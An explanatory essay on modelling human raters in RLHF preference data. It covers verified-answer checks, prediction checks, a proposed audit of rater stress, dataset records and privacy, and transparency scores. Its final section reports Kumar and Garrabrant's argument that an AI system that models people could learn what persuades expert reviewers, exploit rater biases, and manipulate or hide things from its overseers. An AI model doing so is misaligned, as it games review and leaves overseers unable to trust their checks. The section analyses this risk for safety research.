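Planting a known bias in the ratings tests only whether a model can detect biases that someone has thought of, in the form they chose. A model that detects a constant preference for longer answers may still miss one that appears only when raters are tired or the subject is unfamiliar.

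### Using verified answers

Questions with verified answers are the most direct way to check a rater's trust value, because the developer can count how often the rater is right. They also help expose reversed rewards and shared errors.

The number of judgments needed rises quickly as the model becomes more detailed. Estimating one rater's accuracy to within roughly 10 percentage points takes about 100 questions. For the 227 raters in the MultiPref dataset, that means 22,700 judgments, or 227,000 if expertise can differ across ten subjects. The raters can all answer the same questions, so the ten-subject model requires only 1,000 verified answers, but the developer has to pay for all 227,000 judgments.

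*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and regular audits for raters whose standards change over time. Giving raters similar questions with verified answers each month would reveal such a change. This would work less well if they recognised the test questions and took more care over them.

### Comparing predicted and observed disagreement

Most models of raters predict how often people will disagree, and a developer with several votes on each pair can check that prediction against the actual rate of disagreement. If a model predicts a 64–36 split on a group of pairs and the votes split 92–8, its scores or its assumptions about the raters are wrong.

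PEBS includes a related check, a formula that uses the variation between raters in a small sample of ratings to predict how much the method will reduce the error on the full dataset. It predicted a reduction of 8.43% on PRISM, where the actual reduction was 8.58%. It was also within 0.2 percentage points on three other datasets, although one of those matches was guaranteed because each group of ratings was so large that the method barely adjusted anything. On MultiPref, however, it predicted 17.96% and the actual reduction was 0.47%.

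Raj attributes the failure to the formula's assumption of numerical ratings whose variation follows a bell curve, whereas MultiPref records ordered preferences. This shows the advantage of explicit assumptions, because the model made a definite prediction and the prediction's failure pointed to a particular problem. The check can't distinguish between models that make the same predictions, as the different versions of the length example do.

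### A proposed audit of raters' working conditions

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test whether stress changes what raters prefer. They hypothesise that people under sustained stress favour answers that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, offer unconditional validation and delay practical advice. Many raters work for the same contractors, with similar schedules and material, so their preferences could shift in the same direction.

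The psychological strain could come from earlier work, such as labelling violent content, or from comparing answers to prompts about abuse or self-harm. The researchers acknowledge that most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that much less evidence covers people who compare answers.

Suppose strain affects 20% of ratings and makes a comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those ratings. The answer's overall share of the votes then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. If that takes it from 50% to 53%, its fitted score rises by about 0.12 relative to the alternative. In the idealised account of training, this raises the odds of producing the answer by only 13% at s = 1, but more than triples them at s = 10.

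Such a shift would be hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters cast one vote each and work in groups of 200, and votes within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Under the formula the researchers use, this divides the effective number of votes by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, leaving the equivalent of about 48 independent votes. Chance would then typically move the result by about 7 percentage points, which could easily hide a 3-point shift.

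Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

| Prediction | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content builds up | Each rater's votes and exposure over time |
| The style is strongest in answers about trauma or loneliness, and weakest in neutral answers | A model's answers to different kinds of prompt |
| Models trained under different rating conditions differ most on distressing prompts | Answers from models with known rating conditions |
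| Affected models give more validation, relative to practical advice, to distressed users | The same |
| Affected models more often offer support where others give a standard safety refusal | The same |

Only the first prediction is about raters. The others describe how a trained model would write, and a company might produce the same style on purpose because it wants a warm chatbot. Even the first prediction would need a careful test, because raters' preferences might appear to change when only the prompts had changed.

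Ideally, the records would show who cast each vote and when, what that person had seen before, how long they had worked, when they took breaks and what support they had. Without full records, auditors could estimate session lengths from timestamps and count how many of a person's recent prompts were about distressing subjects. The hypothesis would look stronger if preferences still drifted as exposure increased after allowing for changes in the topics, instructions and models, and weaker if they stayed stable.

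Testing the reward model on held-out votes wouldn't reveal the problem, because those votes would come from the same strained raters. A controlled experiment could compare people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions, but the researchers note that this would need ethical review.

The version of the paper dated 30 September 2026 reports no test of the hypothesis. It describes a planned pilot study of three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, using five answers from each stage to each of 200 prompts. The pilot is meant to test whether the proposed measures of style are reliable. Another language model, GPT-4o, provided the preference ratings for the new comparisons in Tulu's training, so the pilot can't show what stress does to people, but it might show whether an AI judge passes its own style on to the model it rates.

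### Who has the records?

Few public datasets contain enough information for these checks. PRISM is one of the best, with stable rater identities, timestamps and personal characteristics such as age and education. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has four votes on each of 10,461 comparisons, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary online workers. MultiPref also identifies the raters and records how long they spent on each judgment. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* notes that many other open preference datasets don't either.

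More detailed records would also reduce raters' privacy. PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, so someone who knew a participant's country, age and education might be able to identify them. Their ratings could then reveal their political views. A history of breaks, workload and distress would be even more sensitive, especially if an employer could use it to decide whom to keep. Replacing names with codes would reduce the risk but not remove it. Instead of publishing the records, developers could let an independent auditor analyse them.

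Outsiders know little about the data behind the leading commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about their main models. Twelve points were for explaining how the company acquired its data, including the sources of new human-made data and the workers' instructions, pay and protections. OpenAI earned one of the twelve, Anthropic three, Google and Meta four each, and IBM all twelve. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earned none of the five points on the properties of their data, one of which was for giving an outside party direct access to it.

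None of the 100 points was for explaining how a company models its raters, so the scores don't show whether these companies give every rater the same β or have described a richer model somewhere else. The scores are also for models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and the companies may have disclosed more since. But IBM's full marks suggest a company can disclose much more than most do.

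### Could accurate models of people be dangerous?

Kumar and Garrabrant, AI safety researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2019 for caution about advanced AI systems that use models of people. They counted any model of what people approve of, which would include even a standard reward model.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that richer models of raters make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network and human experts review the plan. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, a plan that looks good to the experts probably is good. If it also knows what persuades experts, their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

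A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 10% of the plans the system might produce are good, and 90% of the good ones look good to the experts. If only 5% of the bad plans look good, a plan that passes review has a 67% chance of being good. If knowledge of the experts lets the system make half the bad plans look good, that chance falls to 17%.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the system. A system that understands human preferences but has the sign of its goal reversed would pursue what people least want, whereas a reversed goal about solving puzzles would probably do less harm. Fitting raters' trust can reverse the reward, which is a small example of the first mistake. Accurate knowledge of people would also make it easier for a system to manipulate them or hide what it was doing.

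A correct model of rater bias could reduce a system's incentive to exploit that bias. If raters prefer long answers, a standard reward model gives higher scores to long answers, and the system learns to impress raters with length. Treating the preference as a bias removes this incentive. A list of raters' biases could help someone manipulate them, but the developer can keep the list separate from the system and train it only on the corrected scores. This protection is limited for language models, which can learn about human psychology from their training text.

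Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding models of people has drawbacks. Human preferences are a major source of information about what would be useful, and goals that developers write by hand often leave out something important. Removing the model of people also wouldn't make review fully independent. If developers keep rejecting and adjusting a system until its work looks good, they may end up with one that fools them, although Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than in a system that models people.

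They conclude that developers should either model people very well or not model them at all, though they don't claim their arguments are decisive. Not modelling people is more realistic for some tasks than others. A system that proves theorems can learn from a program that checks its proofs, but one that comforts a grieving user needs some understanding of people, no matter who rates its answers.
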